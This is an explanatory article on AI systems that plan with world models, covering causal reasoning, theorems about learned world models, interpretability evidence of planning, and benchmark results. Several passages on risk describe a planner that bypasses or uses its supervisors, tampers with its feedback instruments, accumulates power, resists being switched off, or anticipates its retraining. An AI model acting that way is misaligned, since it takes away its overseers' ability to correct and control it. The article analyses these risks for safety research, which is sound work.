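# Risks and side effects of AI systems that plan over real-world cause and effect

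## What a planner is and what a perfect one would be

In artificial intelligence (AI), a planner is a system that uses a model of consequences to choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A navigation device that compares routes before recommending one is a simple planner, and so is a chess program that looks several moves ahead. Both work within a small world, a road map or a board, where little can happen that the designers did not foresee. Designers can foresee less when the planner's model covers the real world, including people and institutions, and its actions take effect there. Such a planner can do harm if its predictions are wrong, as any machine can when it malfunctions, but also if its predictions are right and it finds an effective route to a goal that leaves out something people care about.

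Human planning is the model case. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a traveller bound for New York who buys a flight, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. The traveller has an aim, some knowledge of how airports work, and a series of steps that makes sense only given both. By this standard, the Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but a thermostat does not, because it reacts to the temperature without any model of what its switching will cause.

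### World model, objective, search and execution

Most planners have four parts: a world model, an objective, a search over possible sequences of actions, and execution with replanning.

The world model is whatever in the system predicts the next state of its surroundings, given the present state and an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as

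sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ, e)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is the action, and e is the environment, such as a particular kitchen. The formula gives a probability distribution p over the next state, sₜ₊₁, because the same action can have different outcomes. The planner chains these predictions to work out where a series of actions would lead. A world model need not copy every detail of its subject. The planner also rarely sees the state directly and has to infer it from partial observations, such as camera images. Zhu warns that the term "world model" remains loosely defined and that people apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict the effects of actions.

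The objective is the goal, reward or score by which the planner ranks outcomes. In Zhu's formulation, a reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the planner tries to maximise the expected total over T steps, where T is the horizon, or how far ahead the planner counts consequences. A plain goal, which a plan either meets or fails to meet, seldom suffices once outcomes are uncertain. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* describes an agent whose only goal is to minimise the probability of injury in a car accident. It would never get into a car, and it would also avoid pavements and the ground floor of any building, since these add a little to the risk. The designer therefore has to specify how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another.

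Planners need a search method because even short plans have too many variants to try them all. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a common shortcut, the cross-entropy method, on simulated tasks such as pushing a block to a target. The planner draws 300 candidate sequences of movements at random and runs each through the world model. It scores them by how close the predicted end state is to the goal, keeps the best 30, and draws a new batch near those. After 30 rounds, it carries out the average of the best candidates.

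The planner then executes its plan. It acts, observes what happened and plans again from the new situation. An agent in the real world cannot know in advance what its actions will cause, so planning has to produce something closer to a policy than to a fixed list of steps. A policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has observed and done so far to its next action. The word "plan" covers both policies and fixed lists.

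### The choice rule

A standard rule for choosing among plans takes one line:

π* = arg max over π of Σₒ P(o | do(π)) · U(o)

Here π is a plan, and o is an outcome, meaning a whole course of events up to the horizon. U(o) is the outcome's utility, a number that expresses how well it meets the objective. P(o | do(π)) is the probability that o occurs if the planner carries out π. Σₒ adds up utility times probability over all outcomes to give the plan's expected utility, and "arg max" picks the plan with the highest expected utility. *Planning with Uncertainty* lists abilities, beliefs and preferences as three things an agent's decision depends on. In this rule, the agent's abilities determine which plans are available, its beliefs determine the probabilities, and its preferences determine the utilities.

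Suppose a good outcome is worth 10, a mediocre one 4 and a disaster −100. A bold plan has a 90% chance of the good outcome and a 10% chance of disaster, so its expected utility is 9 − 10 = −1. A cautious plan has a 50% chance of the good outcome, a 49% chance of the mediocre one and a 1% chance of disaster, so its expected utility is 5 + 1.96 − 1 = 5.96. A planner that maximizes expected utility selects the cautious plan, although the bold one is much more likely to produce the good outcome. If the designer had forgotten to set a value for disaster, leaving it at zero, the planner would have selected the bold plan, with an expected utility of 9 against 6.96.

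A planner may also be unsure which world model is right. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described the usual approach in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. The planner works out how good an action would be under each of its hypotheses about the world, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely it considers that hypothesis. Cohen has also worked on a more pessimistic rule, in which the planner judges an action by its worst case among the hypotheses that remain plausible.

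Few real systems compute any of this exactly, and Carlsmith does not require them to. He counts a system as planning if it approximates using a causal model to choose actions for an objective, closely enough that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does so. The system does not need an explicit utility function, and it may consist of many parts, none of which plans by itself.

### Why a planner needs causes

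The "do" in the choice rule is notation from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. It marks an intervention, in which someone sets a variable by acting on it rather than observing its value. This difference can reverse a decision. For example, a planner might have a hospital's records of 200 patients, half of them mild cases and half severe, and have to recommend a new drug for everyone or for no one.

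| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild cases | 80 | 68 (85%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 100 severe cases | 20 | 7 (35%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 75 (75%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The drug lowers the recovery rate by five points in both mild and severe cases. The bottom row shows a higher recovery rate for those who took it (75%, against 50% for the others) only because most of them were not very ill. These overall rates are correct as a forecast about patients in these records, but they are a poor guide to whether to give the drug. If the hospital treats all 200 patients, 60% recover, compared with 65% if it treats none. A planner that based its decision on the bottom row would treat everyone, and ten fewer patients would recover than if it had treated no one.

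The arithmetic shows where the error enters. The rate among observed drug-takers weights the two groups by their share among drug-takers:

P(recovery | drug) = 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.75

The rate under a decision to treat everyone weights them by their share among all patients, because the decision overrides whatever used to determine who got the drug:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.60

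*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the general form of this correction as P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), where z is the variable that influences both treatment and recovery, in this case severity. The formula holds only if severity is the sole common influence on the two. The planner cannot confirm this assumption from the records and has to get it from somewhere else.

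Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The effect need not be a full reversal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, a treatment helps men (about 61% recover, against 57% without it) and women (44% against 40%), but the advantage vanishes when the figures for both sexes are combined. The finer breakdown is not always the one to trust, either. Under what Pearl (2013) calls the sure-thing theorem in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, an action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. This condition holds in the hospital example because a drug cannot change how ill the patients were before they took it.

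The same numbers could come from a different situation, in which the drug was assigned at random and the rows are patients with low and high blood pressure, measured after treatment. The drug now works partly by lowering blood pressure, so 80 of the 100 people who took it have low blood pressure afterwards, compared with 20 of the 100 who did not. Treating everyone would then give 75% and treating no one 50%, so the bottom row is the right guide. The same data support opposite decisions in the two situations, and more data of the same kind would not settle the choice, so the planner has to know what affects what.

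Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association, P(y | x), concerns what one observation tells us about another, such as how likely a patient who took the drug is to recover. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns the effect of acting, such as how likely a patient is to recover if we give them the drug. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen, such as whether a patient who took the drug and stayed ill would have recovered without it. A controlled trial can answer the intervention question but leaves the counterfactual one open, because nobody can treat the same patient again from the start. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses these levels, placing supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, at association, and multi-armed bandits, which repeatedly pick one of several options and observe the payoff,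 at intervention.

Planning requires at least the level of intervention, because evaluating a plan means predicting what would happen if the planner acted on it. Passive observation alone is not enough to make those predictions, however large the dataset. According to Pearl, a planner can gain interventional knowledge by trying out its own actions, as a child does in play. It can also use the results of other people's experiments, or combine records with causal assumptions, as in the hospital example. Theorists have since offered proofs that sufficiently capable agents must have world models of some kind.

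### The perfect planner and two related terms

A perfect planner has an accurate causal model of the real world and a search that always finds the best available plan. The phrase describes an idealisation, like the frictionless plane in physics, and is not an established technical term. No such system exists, and limits on measurement and computing are obstacles to building one. An accurate model can still leave outcomes uncertain. For the roll of a fair die, the best a perfect planner can do is give each face a probability of one in six.

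Early planning research used a different idealisation. *Planning for Contingencies*, a paper from the 1990s, describes the "perfect knowledge assumptions" of classical planning. One is that all change in the world comes from the planner's own actions, so nobody else borrows the car and empties the tank. In such a world the planner needs no contingency plans. The perfect planner is less artificial, since it has to deal with chance and other people, and gets the probabilities right.

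An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that both halves of the definition are necessary. They replaced the learned world model with the simulator's true dynamics and left the search unchanged. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a block-pushing task but fell slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%, on a task that involved passing through a doorway into the next room. In 127 of the 139 failed block-pushing attempts and 86 of the 87 failed doorway attempts, neither of the planner's two searches produced a candidate that would have reached the goal. With the learned world model back in place, a second model, which had learned from demonstrations which movements look promising, raised success to 94.7% on block-pushing and 99.2% on the doorway task. The experiment covered only two simulated tasks under one search budget, and a larger budget might have closed some of the gap.

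The definition does not specify an objective, so a perfect planner could serve a good goal, a bad one or a carelessly worded one equally well. The idealisation is useful for thinking about risk because better prediction and longer search will not remove any harm that a perfect planner would still cause. The remedy has to come from the objective, from limits on what the planner can do, or from the people who direct it.

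One term close to "planner" is "long-term planning agent". *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen's central example is a long-horizon reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a long period. The definition requires a long horizon but no particular level of skill, so it includes a clumsy system with a ten-year goal and excludes a perfect planner that considers consequences only until this evening. The paper focuses on agents that plan over long horizons far more effectively than people, and it proposes barring developers from building sufficiently capable ones. Cohen grants that some long-term planning agents would be benign, even "magnificent", but he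 worries that nobody knows how to build those.

Carlsmith describes systems with three properties. Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means that it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not necessarily a planner, since it may not have chosen the text to promote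 any objective of its own. A perfect planner would have strategic awareness, because power is part of the world that it models accurately. Whether it had advanced capability would depend on what means people gave it to act.

Harm can start in any part of a planner. A faulty world model yields plans that hurt the people they should help, as in the hospital that trusts the bottom row. An accurate one is dangerous in a different way because it includes the planner's supervisors, so a plan can bypass or use them. The objective may omit things that matter. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* explains why this becomes more likely as models are learned from data. Engineers used to write the model and goal together by hand, but a person who sets a goal for a learned model may not know everything the model contains, and may expect the planner to interpret the goal with common sense.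 The search returns the highest-scoring plan, which may use means that nobody would have approved, or accumulate money and influence that would help with almost any goal. During execution the planner depends on feedback, and if it can tamper with the instruments that deliver the feedback, it can raise its score without doing the task. A planner with none of these faults would still carry out the wishes of whoever gives the orders, even if those wishes are harmful.

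## What planning requires beyond recognising patterns

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs a world model to act well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that it does not, because the world is its own best model. He held that a robot can behave intelligently by continually sensing its surroundings and reacting to them, without any internal picture of them. "Model-free" reinforcement learning also does without a world model. The learner adjusts its policy directly by strengthening actions that led to reward, and no part of it is designed to predict what an action will cause. The AI researcher Yann LeCun disagrees with this approach and proposed in 2022 to build a world model into the agent's architecture.

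There are good arguments both for and against giving agents an explicit world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that model-free agents now handle a wide range of tasks, and that accurate models of real systems are very hard to learn. But an agent with an explicit model needs less data and can apply what it knows to new tasks.

A system designed to be "model-free" may still learn a world model during training. Zhu explains how this could happen in a language model, which learns by predicting the next word. Its training text is full of people's actions and their consequences. Depending on the passage, a good prediction may require working out what someone will do, what an action will lead to, or which action would explain a change. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show that, under certain assumptions, a capable enough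 agent must contain a world model, whether or not anyone designed one.

### Adapting to change requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked what an agent must know to cope when its environment changes. They model the environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent makes one decision, which a utility function scores. Before the decision, someone intervenes on the environment by fixing a variable, shifting its values, or picking one of several such changes at random. The agent knows the intervention, or the odds of each possible one, but cannot practise first. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision.

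If an agent has zero regret under every such intervention, the full causal model of everything that influences the utility can be worked out from its decisions: which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. If its regret is small, only an approximate model can be worked out. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable makes outcomes more erratic but leaves their average unchanged.

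The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. A small example shows the method. An agent earns one point for guessing correctly whether a room is warm. When someone switches the heater on, the room is warm 80% of the time. An observer who knows the scoring rule but not the 80% can work it out from the agent's guesses:

1. The observer sets up a lottery and tells the agent the odds. With probability q, someone switches the heater on and leaves the rest to nature. Otherwise, someone makes sure that the room is cold.
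2. The room is now warm with probability 0.8q, so a perfect guesser answers "cold" while 0.8q is below one half and "warm" once it is above.
3. The observer raises q and sees the answer change at q = 0.625. Dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives 0.8.

The observer then repeats the procedure with the heater switched off. If the two probabilities differ, the heater affects the warmth. If the heater and the warmth were only correlated, say because people run the heater only on days when the sun warms the room anyway, the two probabilities would be equal.

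Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot try out random decisions. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI system that could adapt in the same way would need the same knowledge.

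Recognising patterns is not enough here because, as in the hospital example, knowing how often two variables occur together is not enough to determine what affects what. An agent adapting to a new setting must therefore work this out too, which Richens and Everitt treat as a hidden problem of causal discovery. If the training data are not sufficient to solve that problem, no learning method will make the agent reliable under all the changes that the theorem covers.

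The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, which is more than anyone could expect of a real system. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This assumption fits a system that labels images, but it excludes planning in the ordinary sense, where one action sets up the next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

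### Reaching distant goals requires predictions

The 2025 theorem deals with agents that act over many steps. Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. They also assume that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, that these probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

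A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate d if its chance of reaching any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − d) times the best achievable chance. With d = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent would, though it may still rarely succeed if the goal is hard.

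Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can compute an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

The observer does this by asking either-or questions. Suppose pressing a certain button opens a door 30% of the time, and the observer wants to learn this figure. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can reach in two ways. If the agent first turns left, it is betting low and succeeds if the door opens at most k times in ten presses. If it first turns right, it is betting high and succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The observer needs to see only the first move to know which bet the agent has taken.

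| k | Chance that the low bet succeeds | Chance that the high bet succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent bets high when k is 2 or less and low when k is 3 or more. The observer divides the switching point, 3, by the ten presses and gets 0.3, the correct probability. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse bet if it is at least half as good as the better one. It could switch anywhere between k = 2 and k = 4, so the observer's estimate would lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

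More presses give a more precise estimate but make the goal deeper. Each press adds two subgoals (getting to the button and pressing it, then seeing the right result), and the opening move adds one. A question with m presses therefore has depth 2m + 1, and one with ten presses requires an agent that can handle goals of depth 21. The bound tightens with n because only agents that can handle deeper goals can answer questions with more presses.

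For an event with P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 at n = 2, which is uninformative because any guess between 0 and 1 would be off by at most 0.5. At n = 51, the bound is 0.105. An agent that fails much more often can still contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound is 0.1 at n = 501.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at n = 501 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.002, or twice the event's probability. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. Many of the accidents people most want to prevent are similarly rare.

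An agent that cares only about the next state needs no world model. It has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

They also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With questions of up to depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The researchers had built these agents with an explicit world model inside, so the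 experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from choices alone, but does not test whether model-free training produces one.

### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 proof covers only agents that never act at random and that see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. For agents that randomise, the result holds only if their failure rate is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the low bet and the high bet every time would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing.

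Oddly, the extension to hidden states implies that an agent that reaches its goals often enough must encode the transition probabilities even if all states look identical to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no navigation skill. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the button as often as it needs to, so only the opening bet requires knowledge. The result might not hold if slowness were penalised.

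The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can reach a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observes the same thing in every state could be optimal while knowing nothing about the probabilities. Researchers do not yet know which parts of the world such an agent would have to model.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal offers two sequences, such as the door opening on all of r presses or staying shut on all of s presses. An agent can therefore be far less general than the 2025 theorem assumed and still contain a world model.

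### What the theorems leave open

None of these results shows that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and nothing about what the agent does with it. If an enormous table listed the right first move for every goal, an observer could extract the transition probabilities from it with the same either-or questions, even though the table never predicts or compares anything.

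Because the 2025 theorem and its 2026 extension assume that an agent can always get from any state to any other, they also exclude irreversible events, which matter for risk. Neither covers an environment in which someone can switch the agent off for good or a species can die out.

An agent can know what its actions lead to without knowing how the world works. Suppose two variables always change in the same step, such as a boiler's temperature and pressure. An agent can learn exactly how each action changes both and still not know whether the temperature drives the pressure or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A planner may therefore perform very well until someone changes its environment in a way its experience did not cover.

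Brooks's position in the original dispute still holds for agents that react to the present moment, and the result on short-sighted agents supports it. It fails for agents that can reliably reach many distant goals, at least in environments like those in the theorems. Training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Where data are too scarce or the system is too complex for anyone to learn such a model, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks.

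### Evidence of planning inside trained networks

To find out whether a network uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt describe a well-known study of a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, yet it represented the board in its internal activity. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that could not have come up in training. This is good evidence that the network represents the current state, but weaker evidence that it plans, because it only had to predict which moves were legal.

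In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for planning in a network that had learned to play Sokoban through model-free training. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where it would later move and which way it would push each box. The probes found such plans before the network acted on them. When the researchers wrote a different plan into the activity, the network's behaviour changed accordingly. Over successive internal steps, the plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much as in a textbook search algorithm. The network also solved more puzzles when given extra computing steps before its first move.

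*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a simpler kind of planning. Anthropic's researchers gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that led up to this word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", it ended in "green".

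A probe trained on labelled examples can mislead, because it may supply some of the structure it appears to find. Interventions like those in the Sokoban and rhyming studies reduce this worry by showing that the representation affects behaviour. The two studies establish that ordinary training can produce planning without anyone designing it. But they cover only a puzzle with fixed rules and the choice of a word a few steps ahead, so they don't show how far large models plan internally about events in the world.

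### Other capabilities that a planner needs

Besides a world model, a planner needs a search, and it has to break its goal into subgoals to keep that search manageable. Ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion possible sequences. A planner with a good halfway point can search for a route to that point and then for a route onwards, which takes two searches of 100,000 sequences each. The hard part is finding a halfway point that is on the way to the goal. Subgoals also have to succeed one after another. If each has a 95% chance, a chain of ten succeeds 60% of the time and a chain of fifty only 8% of the time, unless the planner detects failures and replans.

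A planner in an unfamiliar setting may also have to **experiment to learn causes**. The agents in the 20-state simulation could learn from random actions without losing time or doing harm. Real-world experiments take time and have consequences, as they would if a doctor prescribed drugs at random to see what they do. The speed of learning also depends on how quickly the world responds.

**Modelling other agents** is harder than modelling objects, because people change their behaviour when the consequences of their actions change. If a shop cuts its prices, its competitors may do the same, and last year's relation between price and sales would no longer hold. Many methods for discovering causes assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. According to Richens and Everitt, this amounts to assuming that the environment contains no agents. A planner that works among people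 and companies cannot make this assumption.

Finally, a planner in the real world needs a model that includes itself. The theorems treat the agent as acting on the environment from outside. A real AI system runs on computers that somebody owns and can switch off, and its developers test it and may retrain it. A planner whose model omits these facts will misjudge what it can do. If the model includes them, the planner can also predict how its behaviour will affect what its developers do to it next.

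### One model serves any objective

These capabilities matter for risk because a world model can be used for purposes other than the one the agent acquired it for. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decision for any utility function over the variables it covers. With an approximate model, the regret grows in proportion to the model's errors. For example, a model of how drugs interact can help a hospital avoid dangerous combinations or help someone look for them.

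An agent may therefore pick up the knowledge needed for harmful plans while it learns harmless tasks. In the 2025 proof, a limited set of simple either-or tasks is enough to determine a model that could, in principle, support any other task in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why AI systems sometimes show abilities they were not trained for. They also see a benefit, because people could extract the model and use it to check an agent's plans.

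To cause harm using its model of the world, a system would also need an objective that favours the harm, enough search to find a plan, and the means to carry it out. The network may also store the model in a form that the system cannot easily apply to a new purpose. Within their assumptions, the theorems rule out a highly general agent that lacks such a model altogether.

### Is planning a separate capability?

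Not everyone agrees that planning is a distinct capability that raises the risk. Carlsmith, whose 2021 report makes planning central to the case for concern, discussed the question with one of his reviewers. The reviewer's estimates for each step of the argument multiplied to a 0.4% risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. The reviewer had expected a figure closer to 2%, was surprised by the result, and thought that multiplying so many conditions might have lowered it.

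Their disagreement about planning centred on two versions of AlphaGo. The full program simulates possible continuations of the game before it moves. Without this search, the network plays the move it has learned to favour in that position. The reviewer counted only the full program as a planner, because it can improve a decision by thinking longer, without further learning. A network that passes each position once through a fixed number of layers cannot do this. It might do something like a simulation within a single pass, but the reviewer thought this would take very many layers and saw no clear reason to expect it to emerge as networks grow. If "planning" covers both versions, the reviewer could not see what the word distinguishes or why it matters for safety.

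Carlsmith uses the looser sense of planning, which only requires that something like a simulation of the consequences helps determine what the system does. He grants that systems that improve their own policy by thinking are more dangerous, because their behaviour can change without new data. But his main argument about power does not depend on this ability. A system only has to predict, when modelling the consequences of its options, that gaining power would help with its goal. A newly trained system with a better model than its predecessors could make this prediction the first time it faced a suitable situation.

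The network in the Sokoban study had no search component and learned by model-free training, yet it formed plans and made better decisions when it had more time, so it passes even the stricter test. However, the reviewer's doubts concerned networks that make a single pass, and this network is recurrent, which means it runs the same layers repeatedly. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also take more time over a hard problem. The reviewer accepted that single-pass networks were unlikely to be the most important kind in practice.

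It is harder to say how much useful work requires planning in either sense. Carlsmith thinks a great deal of it does, but admits he is surprised by how much systems seem to achieve with something closer to fixed habits. If habits were enough for most valuable tasks, developers could build useful systems that never compare the consequences of gaining power with those of doing without it. Such systems might still learn power-seeking habits in training, which Carlsmith considers possible but a less convincing route to danger. If habits are not enough, developers will have a commercial reason to build planners, however they define the term.

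## How well AI systems plan now and what limits them

Before 2024, language models could rarely solve even simple planning puzzles. The best models now match specialised planning programs on hard puzzles, and one works out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. Results are weaker when the goal is vague or nobody can quickly check whether the work succeeded.

### Problems with known rules

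In a formal planning problem, the planner receives a complete world model: the objects, the starting state, the goal, and every available action with its conditions and effects. For example, a truck in Paris holds a package for London, and a "drive" action moves trucks between connected cities. Such problems test only the ability to search for a plan, and a program can check whether a proposed plan works.

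In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with the winning programs from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They created 360 new tasks of eight kinds used in the competition, and counted any valid plan as a success, however long. They then replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string. This change doesn't affect a conventional planner, but it removes clues that a language model may get from the meaning of words such as "truck" or "drive".

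| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzle types despite the random names, so memory may have contributed to its score. But on the four types it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before. Its results were also uneven across puzzle types. For example, it solved 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The conventional planners ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

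Researchers once used PlanBench, an older test, to show that language models could not plan, but the best scores on it are now close to the maximum. Its block-stacking puzzles have at most five blocks, compared with up to 477 in the newer tasks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that the small model Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the paper's method, in which the model writes a formal description of the problem for a conventional planner to solve. With this method, it solved every problem in three of the four sets.

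### Discovering the rules first

Outside such puzzles, nobody gives the planner a world model. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an agent can build one. In each game, the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, which penalises blind trial and error. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

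By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. This harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. With a second harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels in the second harness. In its notes, it recorded each game's rules and objects in a compact code, along with planned sequences of moves. In a separate test that let it run programs, it wrote simulators and search algorithms and checked their predictions against what happened in the game.

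An earlier model also improved with a better harness. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a memory and a simulator it could program, and the model scored 85.1% on the 25 public games. ARC Prize had measured 13.3% for the model alone. The two tests had different budgets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the model could do much of the reasoning and had trouble keeping track of what it had learned.

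These games are much more forgiving than the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, nothing changes while the agent thinks, and some games have an undo button. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Zvi's *AI #196* reported that newer models, including Astra 6.2 and Gemini Neon, were available by late November, so the scores may already be out of date.

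### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a "time horizon" to measure the length of tasks that a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that typically take people two hours, however long the model works on them. This measure differs from a planner's horizon, which is how far ahead the planner counts consequences.

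METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long an expert would need for each task, records which tasks the model completes, and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. One can write such a curve as

odds of success = (H / t)ᵇ

Here t is the time a task takes a human, H is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4 to the power of 1/b. That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a sixteenth if b is 0.5.

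OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

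Estimates of a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, become uncertain once the model succeeds at most of the available tasks. METR needs failures to locate that point, and it had few tasks long enough to produce them. The January suite in METR (2026) contained 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. The human times for many long tasks were also guesses. METR therefore called values above 16 hours unreliable. Small decisions in the analysis also matter more in this range. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

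A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

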